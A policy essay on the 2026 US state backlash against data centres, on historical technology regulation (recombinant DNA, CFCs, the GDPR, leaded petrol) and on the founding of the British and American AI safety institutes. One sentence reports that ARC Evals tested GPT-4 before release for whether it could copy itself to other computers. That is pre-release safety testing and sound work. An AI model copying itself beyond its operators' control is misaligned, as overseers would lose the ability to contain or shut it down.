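In Maine, Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed a similar bill on April 24. It would have imposed a freeze on data centres above 20 megawatts, and nearly all Democratic legislators had supported it. Mills said the freeze would hurt a part of the state that needed an economic boost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The House voted 72–65 to override her, well short of the two-thirds it needed, as Budion reported in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (2026). In November, Maine voters approved three six-month moratoriums and a partial ban in four local contests.

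### Governors who changed their minds

Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, and Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had both recruited data centres to their states. By August both men's opponents were attacking them over the issue, according to *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (Levy, 2026). Shapiro announced that projects would lose priority for permits and a tax exemption unless they met standards on electricity, water and local outreach. Abbott told regulators to hold up projects while they made sure data centres weren't raising Texans' electricity bills.

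On September 8, Oregon governor Tina Kotek said she supported a data centre moratorium, according to OPB's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). In October she ordered regulators to stop approving air and water permits for data centres until the following July, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026).

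The best evidence that voters changed a politician's position comes from Wisconsin. David Crowley opposed a one-year moratorium on data centres and narrowly won the Democratic primary for governor against a candidate who had campaigned for one. His Republican opponent then ran an advertisement calling him "Data Center David Crowley". Crowley came to support a moratorium and abolishing the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and won the election, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Both candidates seem to have thought that being linked to data centres would lose Crowley votes.

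Abbott changed position but still lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Democrats did well across the country, so his defeat is weak evidence of how data centres in particular affected the vote.

Fear of losing an election can't explain every governor's position. Josh Stein of North Carolina and Bob Ferguson of Washington don't face voters again until 2028. Stein still called for an end to all of his state's tax breaks for data centres (Skibell, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*, 2026), and Ferguson wants to end Washington's last exemption for new data centres (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). Both governors may simply want the revenue. The tax breaks cost some states more than $1 billion a year (National Conference of State Legislatures [NCSL], 2026).

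### What is in force and what is only promised

*Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 12 of the 34 governors whose victories were clear the day after the election supported a ban or moratorium. Most still have to turn that position into a rule, and some will need their legislatures to agree.

| State | Measure | Status | Source |
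|---|---|---|---|
| New York | One-year pause on permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | In force since July | Beveridge & Diamond |
| Oregon | Pause on air and water permits until July 2027 | In force since October | The Corvallis Advocate |
| Texas | Halt to new grid connections during an audit | Imposed by September | McGuireWoods |
| Illinois | Halt to new sales tax exemptions until lawmakers set tougher standards | Imposed by August | Levy |
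| Arizona | Three-year suspension of the sales tax exemption | Agreed with lawmakers by August | Levy |
| Maine | Freeze on data centres above 20 megawatts | Vetoed in April | Budion |
| New Hampshire | Temporary pause on construction | Proposed for the 2027 budget | Data Center Watch |
| Washington | End to the last tax exemption for new data centres, with rules on power and water | Proposed; needs the legislature | Robinson |

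Legislatures have often done less than governors or campaigners wanted. In North Carolina, the budget deal would trim the tax breaks that Stein hoped to abolish, according to Skibell's *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax* (2026). ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate* (2026) counted around 200 bills on data centres filed across the country and 30 laws enacted in 16 states.

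### Why local pressure worked

Data centres are easy for residents to fight because the harm is local. People can picture the farmland they would lose, and those who live near an existing site can hear its servers and diesel generators. Levy describes angry residents packing council meetings that used to be sleepy. The local officials who decide on a project have to face those residents at the meeting and often at the next election.

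Residents can object to a project only if they know about it, so Ferguson's plan would ban public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centres.

Opponents also need only one refusal to stop a project. Suppose a project needs four approvals, for zoning, water, pollution and a grid connection, and has an 80% chance of getting each. If the decisions are independent, its chance of getting all four is 41%. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused to rezone four areas of residential land for industry, which was enough to keep data centres off those sites.

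Opponents of a data centre can stop it by blocking one of the approvals it needs, but campaigners for a frontier AI law have to win all of them. The same public pressure can therefore achieve much more against a data centre than for a safety law.

### Were people voting against AI?

Most opponents seem to have been more worried about bills, land and water than about AI itself. In the TrueDot poll, voters named higher electricity bills more often than harm from AI. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that ranchers everywhere feared for their water supplies. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years.

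The measures are mostly about the buildings. Bonatesta explains that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. This rule could apply to a factory, but it wouldn't apply to a data centre below all three limits, no matter how dangerous the AI models it ran.

AI is the reason new data centres are so big. Small data centres attracted little attention for decades, but some of the new ones are much larger than football stadiums and use more energy than a small city. Residents can object to their size and energy use without having any opinion about AI.

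Some opponents also object to AI itself. NY Renews included threatened jobs in its complaints, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed banning AI data centres until the country has national safeguards (Ryan, 2026, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). Pollsters could find out how common this objection is by asking people whether they would still oppose a quiet data centre that pays for its own power and uses little water.

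### The case for building

A town that refuses a data centre may give up jobs, investment and a large amount of property tax. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Associated Press that towns could also miss out on payments from technology companies, and that data centres encourage investment in American manufacturing. Data centres also have some support outside the industry. In Maryland, Governor Wes Moore has had to weigh labour support for them against calls for regulation from environmentalists and community groups (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Moore wanted to 'supercharge' Maryland data centers. Now he's changing course*).

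The argument is strongest when the developer pays for its own electricity and a normal share of tax, and much weaker when the state waives sales tax and households pay for new power lines. The costs and benefits can also fall on different people, since the host town collects the property tax while everyone on the same grid may pay higher bills.

### Does refusing a data centre make AI safer?

Frontier AI needs a lot of computing power, so a severe shortage of data centres could slow its development. A few local refusals probably won't cause a shortage, because developers can go elsewhere. If each town has a 41% chance of approving a project, as in the example above, a developer that can try three towns has a 79% chance of finding at least one that agrees. A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, although companies could still build abroad. Even a successful moratorium would limit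 only the amount of computing power, and companies could use what they had to train dangerous models without testing them.

Local bans do even less to protect jobs. AI models work over the internet, so an accountant in Ohio can lose her job to software running in Virginia. If enough places refused data centres, AI might become more expensive and replace workers more slowly, but one town can't protect its workers by refusing a data centre. It may also lose some construction jobs.

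The backlash could still help advocates of AI safety if it makes politicians more willing to confront AI companies. But politicians can also respond to it by setting rules for data centres, which is easier than regulating AI. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centres and asked for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Shapiro's conditions cover electricity, water and local outreach, and a company that meets all of them can still train the same models there.

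## When have governments acted on technology harms without voter demand?

Residents could stop a data centre because they knew about it, lived near it and often had a vote on it. Hardly anyone is in that position with a frontier AI model that might help somebody build a weapon. But governments have restricted technologies even when few people based their votes on the issue. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though it was hardly an election issue anywhere. In other cases officials heard serious warnings and did almost nothing for decades. Two theories from political science help explain the difference.

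### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that the politics of a policy depends on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* describes how he sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s, because he doubted the popular theory that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, sets out the four types of politics that Wilson described:

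| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The benefits total $2 billion and the costs $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company would spend a few million dollars to stop it, and almost nobody would write to a legislator over $20. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because the rule needs an entrepreneur, a politician, official or campaigner who takes up the cause of people who haven't organised. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) explains that entrepreneurs can rouse the public by revealing a scandal, putting opponents on the defensive or linking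 the policy to values that most people share.

Safety rules for frontier AI fit this type well. Help for displaced workers is closer to client politics if taxpayers fund it, since each taxpayer pays a little and each worker gains a lot. If AI companies had to fund it, both the companies and the workers would have a reason to organise.

Officials may also act without anyone rousing the public, because they don't want a disaster to happen while they are in charge. According to DeLong, Wilson's book shows agencies working hard to avoid whatever they regard as a catastrophe. The US Food and Drug Administration saw the catastrophe as approving a drug that turned out to harm people, rather than leaving patients to die while they waited for a good one. An official with this attitude might restrict a dangerous technology that voters had never heard of, but might also ignore a harm that builds up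 slowly, because it causes no sudden disaster.

Wilson's scheme is weak in assuming that people know who will pay and who will benefit. DeLong reports that another reviewer, Peter Schuck, asked what happens when nobody knows. When a technology is new, people usually don't know who will pay or benefit.

### Why business does well when nobody is watching

Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter enormously to managers but interest almost no one else. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He called policymaking on low-salience issues quiet politics. The abstract of *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

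Legislators may defer to companies because they need someone to explain the technical subjects they vote on, and the people who know most usually work for those companies. Governments often hand such subjects to expert committees, and companies may appoint many of the members. If voters start paying attention, legislators have a reason to look for other advice.

If Culpepper is right, we should rarely see a government impose a costly rule on a united industry while the public isn't paying attention. A government could still act quietly where companies accept the rule or disagree with one another. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) adds that governments can play companies off against each other, as Britain did with its large banks after the financial crisis. Business can also win when the public is paying attention. Swiss business associations persuaded voters to reject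 an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small firms.

### Biologists ask for rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. They often worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the fear that these experiments might cause an epidemic by making viruses more virulent or bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

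Scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In June 1971, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford University to object to Berg's planned experiment with a monkey virus known to cause tumours in hamsters, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on how to resume. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that they decided to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. They also wanted to use strains of *E. coli* so weak that they would die almost at once outside a test tube.

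Few other people were following the subject. Newspapers had paid it "scant attention" before the meeting, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and ran scare headlines after it. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later.

There was very little industry to object, because most of the work took place in universities. Several prominent scientists wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to set one predictable standard for everyone. Others disagreed, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who thought that an agency shouldn't regulate the research it paid for.

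NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. They set four levels of containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. NIH didn't need a new law because it could withhold money from scientists who ignored the guidelines. Fredrickson also liked guidelines because he could revise them more easily than regulations. The National Library of Medicine reports that other federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes most companies as complying voluntarily.

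Critics had good reason to complain about who wrote the rules. David Hogness, who chaired the drafting subcommittee, was inserting unidentified fruit fly genes into bacteria. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, compared this to "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts". At a public hearing on the proposed guidelines, critics asked for more public representation and worried about private research that the rules wouldn't cover. NIH still published guidelines along the lines the scientific experts had recommended, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

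NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had done no harm. Nobody accidentally created an epidemic in the following decades, but that doesn't prove the guidelines worked, because the danger may have been small all along.

### Saving the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, causing more skin cancer and cataracts.

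Americans were alarmed about CFCs at first. Many stopped buying aerosols, Oregon banned CFC sprays in 1975, and a federal ban on most of them took effect in 1978. The alarm then died down, though factories kept using CFCs for other purposes.

The push for a treaty in the 1980s came mainly from scientists and officials. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, kept the negotiations going. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argued for deep cuts. A campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, helped with a 1984 lawsuit that pressed the EPA to use powers Congress had already given it.

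DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had spent years saying that the science was unproven. In 1986, it and the main American industry group began to support an international limit. They probably feared that the United States would otherwise restrict CFCs alone, leaving foreign rivals free to sell them. DuPont could also hope to sell the substitutes. Producers and governments in Britain and France were more reluctant.

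On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Governments later strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the negotiators signed before anyone had firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

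### Europe's data protection law, before and after Snowden

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies and public bodies may do with people's personal data. The harm it addressed was people's loss of control over that data, since websites and phones were collecting far more of it than legislators had imagined when they wrote the previous rules in 1995.

People were only mildly worried about their personal data. In a 2011 European Commission survey, two-thirds of internet users were concerned about releasing it, but a similar share thought that doing so was part of modern life, according to *Why and how does the regulation of emerging technologies occur?* (Goyal, Howlett and Taeihagh, 2021). When the Commission published its draft in January 2012, "virtually no one outside the tech world noticed", Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman wrote for Good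 Authority (2018).

The draft was still fairly strict. It would have required explicit consent and allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's global income. Much of it came from national data protection regulators, who had proposed several of its new features in 2009. Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, then got it through the Commission despite heavy lobbying. *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019) found that the draft was closer to what civil society wanted, even though business groups had dominated the public consultations.

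This case is evidence against the idea that businesses get their way whenever the public isn't paying attention. The regulators seem to have made the difference because they had their own expertise, so Reding didn't have to rely on companies to explain the subject. An AI safety institute could give a government the same advantage.

Companies did much better in the European Parliament, whose members received thousands of proposed amendments. Facebook's lobbyists included a former member of that parliament and a former British MP. American trade officials warned that the law would cost jobs, and the US Justice Department said it would make crime harder to fight. By May 2013 Jan Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, feared that parliament would only water down the existing rules from 1995. On June 6 Reding said that she would accept nothing weaker than those rules.

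The next day newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents suggested that the agency could collect data from Google, Facebook and other companies. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers of the EU's five biggest countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. In the autumn the responsible committee approved a stricter text with only one vote against, and in March 2014 the full parliament passed it with 621 votes in favour. Albrecht said the committee took just two hours to agree on amendments he hadn't expected to get through.

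In its abstract, *Regulating the European data-driven economy* (Laurer and Seidl, 2020) credits existing institutions for the draft law and the Snowden scandal for stopping parliament from weakening it. Hildén doubts that the scandal had as much effect on the final law. National governments also had to approve it through the Council of the EU, and he found that the Council mostly sided with business. The final text resembled the Council's version more than the parliament's. For example, it no longer required all consent to be "explicit", and it included the "risk-based approach" that the American Chamber of Commerce had wanted.

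Both accounts can be right. Suppose strictness is scored from 0 to 10, and the final law is 40% of the way from the Council's position to the parliament's. If the Council is at 4 and Snowden's leaks move the parliament from 3 to 8, the law scores 5.6 instead of 3.6. It is still closer to the Council's position, but much stricter than it would have been without the leaks.

It is harder to say why the parliament acted. Its members faced an election in May 2014, so they may have worried about voters. But newspaper coverage doesn't measure voters' concern, and Rossi offers no evidence that privacy would decide anyone's vote. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, emphasise legitimacy instead. Once people were paying attention, they argue, European institutions didn't want to look controlled by foreign companies. Goyal and colleagues add that the leaks made members of the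 elite worry about their own data. *The four year battle for the protection of your data* (2018), by the campaigners at Bits of Freedom, credits Snowden and Albrecht's team, which is fairly convincing because the campaigners could have claimed more of the credit themselves.

Snowden had exposed government spying, while the GDPR mostly concerned companies. John Higgins of DigitalEurope, an industry group, complained with some justification that Reding was confusing the two, but his objection had little effect.

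### Fifty years of leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from "knocking". Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. Newspapers covered the deaths prominently, and New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol.

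The Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925. Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson, two of the country's leading experts on industrial poisons, warned that lead from exhausts would endanger the public. The industry argued that the additive was essential to progress. A government committee then examined a few hundred drivers and garage workers in Ohio over several months, and concluded in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also recommended further research, but the government left most of that to the industry, which paid the toxicologist Robert Kehoe to do it for decades. His work reassured officials that ordinary exposure was safe.

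The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged that view in 1965 with evidence that Americans carried far more lead than was natural. But the government first acted partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers planned to use to meet the much stricter emissions standards Congress had demanded in 1970. The EPA required large petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974 and, for health reasons, began to cut the lead in other petrol. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued and lost. General Motors had sold its half of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded fuel. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021.

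### Which conditions recur?

| | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | CFCs, 1987 | GDPR, 2016 | Leaded petrol, 1925–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agreed on the need for rules | Mostly | Mostly | Regulators did | No |
| A substitute or safer method existed | Yes | For some uses | Partly | Yes, but less profitable |
| Industry accepted the rules | Hardly any industry yet | In the US, by 1986 | Mostly not | No |
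| Officials could act without a new law | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Security concerns helped | No | No | They cut both ways | No |
| An official or legislator took up the cause | Fredrickson | Tolba, Benedick, Thomas | Reding, Albrecht | Nobody with enough power |

Only two conditions were present in all three successes and absent from the failure: experts broadly agreed that something should be done, and someone in office pushed for it. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because every law has a sponsor, so any success will appear to have had a committed official behind it, while officials who tried hard and failed are mostly forgotten.

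Expert agreement is better evidence, but it can be manufactured. For decades the main experts on leaded petrol depended on the companies that sold it, so officials heard near agreement that it was safe. Experts can also agree on precautions without agreeing on the size of the danger, as they did at Asilomar, where they couldn't say whether recombinant DNA was dangerous at all. AI researchers who disagree about the chance of catastrophe might still agree on which tests a frontier model should pass.

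Industry's position seems to have determined whether quiet politics was enough. NIH could act quietly because the scientists it regulated wanted rules, and a treaty on CFCs became much easier once DuPont accepted limits. Most technology companies opposed the strict parts of the GDPR, and those parts survived only because of a scandal. This pattern fits Culpepper's theory, though four famous cases can't prove it. Divisions within industry also helped governments act. European telephone companies already had to obey stricter privacy rules and wanted the same rules for internet companies, and carmakers eventually had no use for lead.

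The availability of a substitute doesn't explain why governments succeeded in other cases but failed with leaded gasoline. Engineers in the 1920s knew that ethanol also reduced knocking, but it took much more ethanol than lead, and nobody could make as much money from it. With CFCs, the prospect of regulation encouraged companies to develop substitutes, so a government that waits for a convenient alternative before acting may wait a long time.

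Existing powers mainly helped governments act faster. NIH, which could withhold grants, issued its guidelines sixteen months after Asilomar, while the GDPR took more than four years from draft to adoption. In 1925 the Surgeon General had no power to ban leaded petrol. But withholding grants works only on people who need them, which is a serious limitation with AI companies that raise billions from investors.

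Security concerns did little to start any of these rules. Fear of American spying helped the GDPR, but national governments also insisted on exceptions for their own security agencies. AI could well be different, because governments see it as a weapon and a source of national power. This might persuade them to test models for dangerous abilities, or make them reluctant to slow their own companies down.

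### Was the public really absent?

The public was arguably paying some attention in these cases. Americans had been arguing about genetic engineering since the 1960s, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows. In 1975 the *New York Times* connected recombinant DNA to the old idea of creating "armies of obedient slaves". Johnson describes the NIH guidelines as a response to concern from scientists and the public.

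The press record supports part of this objection. The scare headlines appeared more than a year before the guidelines, so Fredrickson was writing the guidelines for an anxious audience. But the headlines appeared nearly four years after Pollack's telephone call and after researchers had paused their own experiments. The public didn't start the process, and the guidelines mostly followed the scientists' plan.

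Public debate grew louder later. As NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the risks of experiments at local universities, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Critics at the time welcomed the wider debate. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* describes cities and towns joining in and molecular biology reaching local front pages for the first time. Cambridge set up its own committee to review experiments, and in 1978 the government added members of the public to the NIH advisory committee. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 but passed none, because they couldn't agree on how strict to be. Garritzmann and his colleagues would expect this result when people care about an issue but disagree.

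Public concern played a larger role in protecting the ozone layer. Alarm about aerosol sprays led to the first US restrictions on CFCs, and it may have taught DuPont that customers could turn against CFCs again. The Montreal Protocol can therefore count as a success achieved without public pressure only if the account starts in the 1980s, after that alarm. The treaty also bound countries such as Britain, where there had been no comparable public backlash against spray cans.

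The 2011 survey shows that many Europeans were already concerned about privacy while companies were winning in parliament over the GDPR. Reding and Albrecht could use that concern once newspapers started to cover it. The draft regulation was more than a year old when Snowden's leaks appeared, so the leaks don't explain why it was written.

Deaths linked to leaded petrol made the front pages, the public was alarmed, and some local authorities banned the fuel before the federal government had decided anything. A report then reassured the public, and drivers went on buying leaded petrol for half a century.

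## Who created the AI safety institutes, and why?

In 2023 Britain and the United States each founded a public body to test frontier AI, though hardly any voters were asking for one. Neither country passed a law to do it. Ministers and a small group of advisers did most of the work of setting the bodies up, encouraged by AI researchers and by the companies whose models the bodies would test. Neither body could force the companies to do anything, which makes their support less surprising.

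### Britain's seven months

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. The Foundation Model Taskforce's first purpose was partly commercial, since ministers wanted it to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Covid-19 vaccines quickly. In June, the government promised the new body "the same agility and delegated authority" (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

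Ian Hogarth, the new chair, was a technology investor who had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". By the time the government appointed him, it was putting safety research first in its description of the taskforce's work. It renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

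On November 1 and 2 Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, reports that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. A smaller group of 11, without China, agreed with the leading AI companies to work together on safety testing.

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day. It put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. But the institute's survival depended on ministers, because it was part of a government department and had no statute or legal powers of its own. It grew quickly and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

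### Why Sunak's government acted

The best-documented reason is that officials didn't know what AI companies were building. Governments developed nuclear weapons themselves, so they could follow the technology's progress from the inside, but with AI they had to ask the companies. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. He told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other but none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

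Clifford has a reason to make his own role sound important, but the official documents match his account. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' ability to build powerful systems was outpacing their ability to make them safe, and that governments needed their own technical expertise before they could regulate. In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak said that companies shouldn't be left to mark their own homework.

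Company leaders also made their case directly. According to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak in Downing Street in May 2023. The government's statement afterwards mentioned existential threats from AI. The visit may help explain why the taskforce's focus moved from adopting AI to making it safe, but not why the taskforce existed, since ministers had announced it a month earlier.

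Researchers were pushing in the same direction. More than a thousand people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. So many warnings came within three months that it is hard to say with much confidence which of them changed ministers' minds.

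Sunak also wanted Britain to lead other countries. The founding paper said Britain was investing more in AI safety than any other nation, and the summit gave Britain, a medium-sized country outside the European Union, a chance to bring America and China into the same talks. Security officials were also involved from early on. The director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board with Bengio. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later argued that democracies had to work together to keep their lead in AI.

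There is much less evidence that Sunak was responding to voters. If he had been trying to win votes by tackling the extreme risks, he probably wouldn't have told the public in that same speech that they were nothing to lose sleep over "right now". He did face an election within fifteen months, and hosting world leaders may have helped him look like a statesman. But AI hardly came up in the campaign for the 2024 election, which he lost.

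A later petition suggests that few people were thinking about the institute. Submitted in May 2025, it asked Parliament to give the institute legal authority to evaluate models before companies released them in Britain. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures and forecast 84 by the deadline. A petition to ban generative AI in the creative industries had 3,199 at the same time. The low count doesn't mean that voters opposed the idea, because petitions need promotion and most voters had probably never heard of the institute.

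### The American institute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute while in London for the summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* covered the two launches together. The timing looks a little competitive, since Sunak had revealed his plans for a UK institute only six days before Harris spoke.

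Biden's order used a defence production law from the Korean War to make the developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The institute had no such power and depended on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024.

NIST was an obvious place for the US institute because Congress had already told the agency to write guidance on managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023, before most of the public warnings. The White House had also persuaded seven leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments that July. Biden himself seems to have been worried. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* sequel about a rogue AI and found "plenty more to worry about".

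Harris talked more about ordinary people than Sunak did. In her London speech she argued that a faulty algorithm could feel existential to an older man who loses his health insurance because of it. This was closer to the harms American civil rights groups had complained about for years. But she was speaking on behalf of possible victims, and didn't claim that voters had demanded a testing institute.

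### Fellows, think tanks and the people who fund them

Some of the pressure for action on catastrophic AI risk came from inside government offices, where donors were paying for staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon got most of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

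This is a cheap way to influence policy. A senator's office may have nobody who understands how companies train frontier models, and a fellow offers that knowledge for free. She might draft questions for a hearing or explain why a bill's definition of "frontier model" doesn't work, and people outside the office may not notice.

Think tanks can also shape policy from outside government. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological threats.

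Critics argued that this money drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and towards catastrophes that might never happen. They also suspected that the money helped established companies, because small rivals would struggle to meet requirements such as licences for powerful models. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had personal ties to Anthropic's leaders.

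Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows work for the offices that choose them. RAND defended its research as independent. Both answers may be true, but a foundation can influence recommendations without dictating them, by mostly funding people who already worry about catastrophe. But companies also spend heavily on lobbying and supply much of the expertise that legislators rely on. Without donors, Congress would probably have heard even more from the companies.

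In December 2023, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST was planning to fund outside research on AI safety, reportedly at RAND, without enough competition or transparency. They supported the agency's work on AI in general.

In Britain, the sharpest recent complaint is about Clifford's job with Anthropic, which he had taken by September 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the job "a global lobbying role" and the conflict of interest "clear" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the government how it would stop ARIA's commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

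Clifford's new job doesn't show that he favoured Anthropic three years earlier, when he was advising Sunak. But even then he was also helping to organise the summit, chairing ARIA and serving as vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. The Frontier AI Taskforce presented these roles as evidence of how well the government was coordinating its work on AI, but they also gave one well-connected person a say in a great deal of British AI policy.

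### What advocates can take credit for

Advocates' clearest contribution was a method for testing AI models before release. ARC Evals, a small non-profit, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in March 2023 to see whether the model could, for example, copy itself to other computers. Governments could therefore adopt a procedure that had already been tried. The British taskforce later made ARC Evals one of its first partners, along with the Center for AI Safety, another donor-funded group.

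They also supplied people. Paul Christiano, who had founded the organisation behind ARC Evals, advised the British taskforce and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute. Few civil servants could have done these jobs, and most other people who could worked for AI companies.

They probably deserve less credit for the institutes' access to models, which seems to have come mainly from Clifford's contacts and from companies that wanted good relations with governments. The companies had reason to favor voluntary testing because it could reassure customers and perhaps delay stricter rules.

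Britain and America would probably have set up some sort of AI body by the end of 2024 even without organised safety advocates. Britain had committed its £100 million before the taskforce turned to safety, NIST was already working on AI risk, and ChatGPT had made governments feel they needed a plan. But the bodies might have been quite different. Britain's could have spent its money on a national AI model, and America's on standards for bias and accuracy. The summit would also have been less likely to focus on frontier models.

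Even the Bletchley agenda was wider than critics sometimes suggest. Clifford told a House of Commons committee that it covered discrimination, electoral interference and misinformation as well as misuse by bad actors. He said the government saw all of these as "dimensions of safety", but that broad definition did not last.

### The cost of doing it quickly

The institutes could start work within months because nobody had to pass a law, but without a law companies could refuse to cooperate. By the spring of 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the British institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Members of the Commons science committee thought this broke the agreement made at Bletchley, and asked the next government to name the companies responsible.

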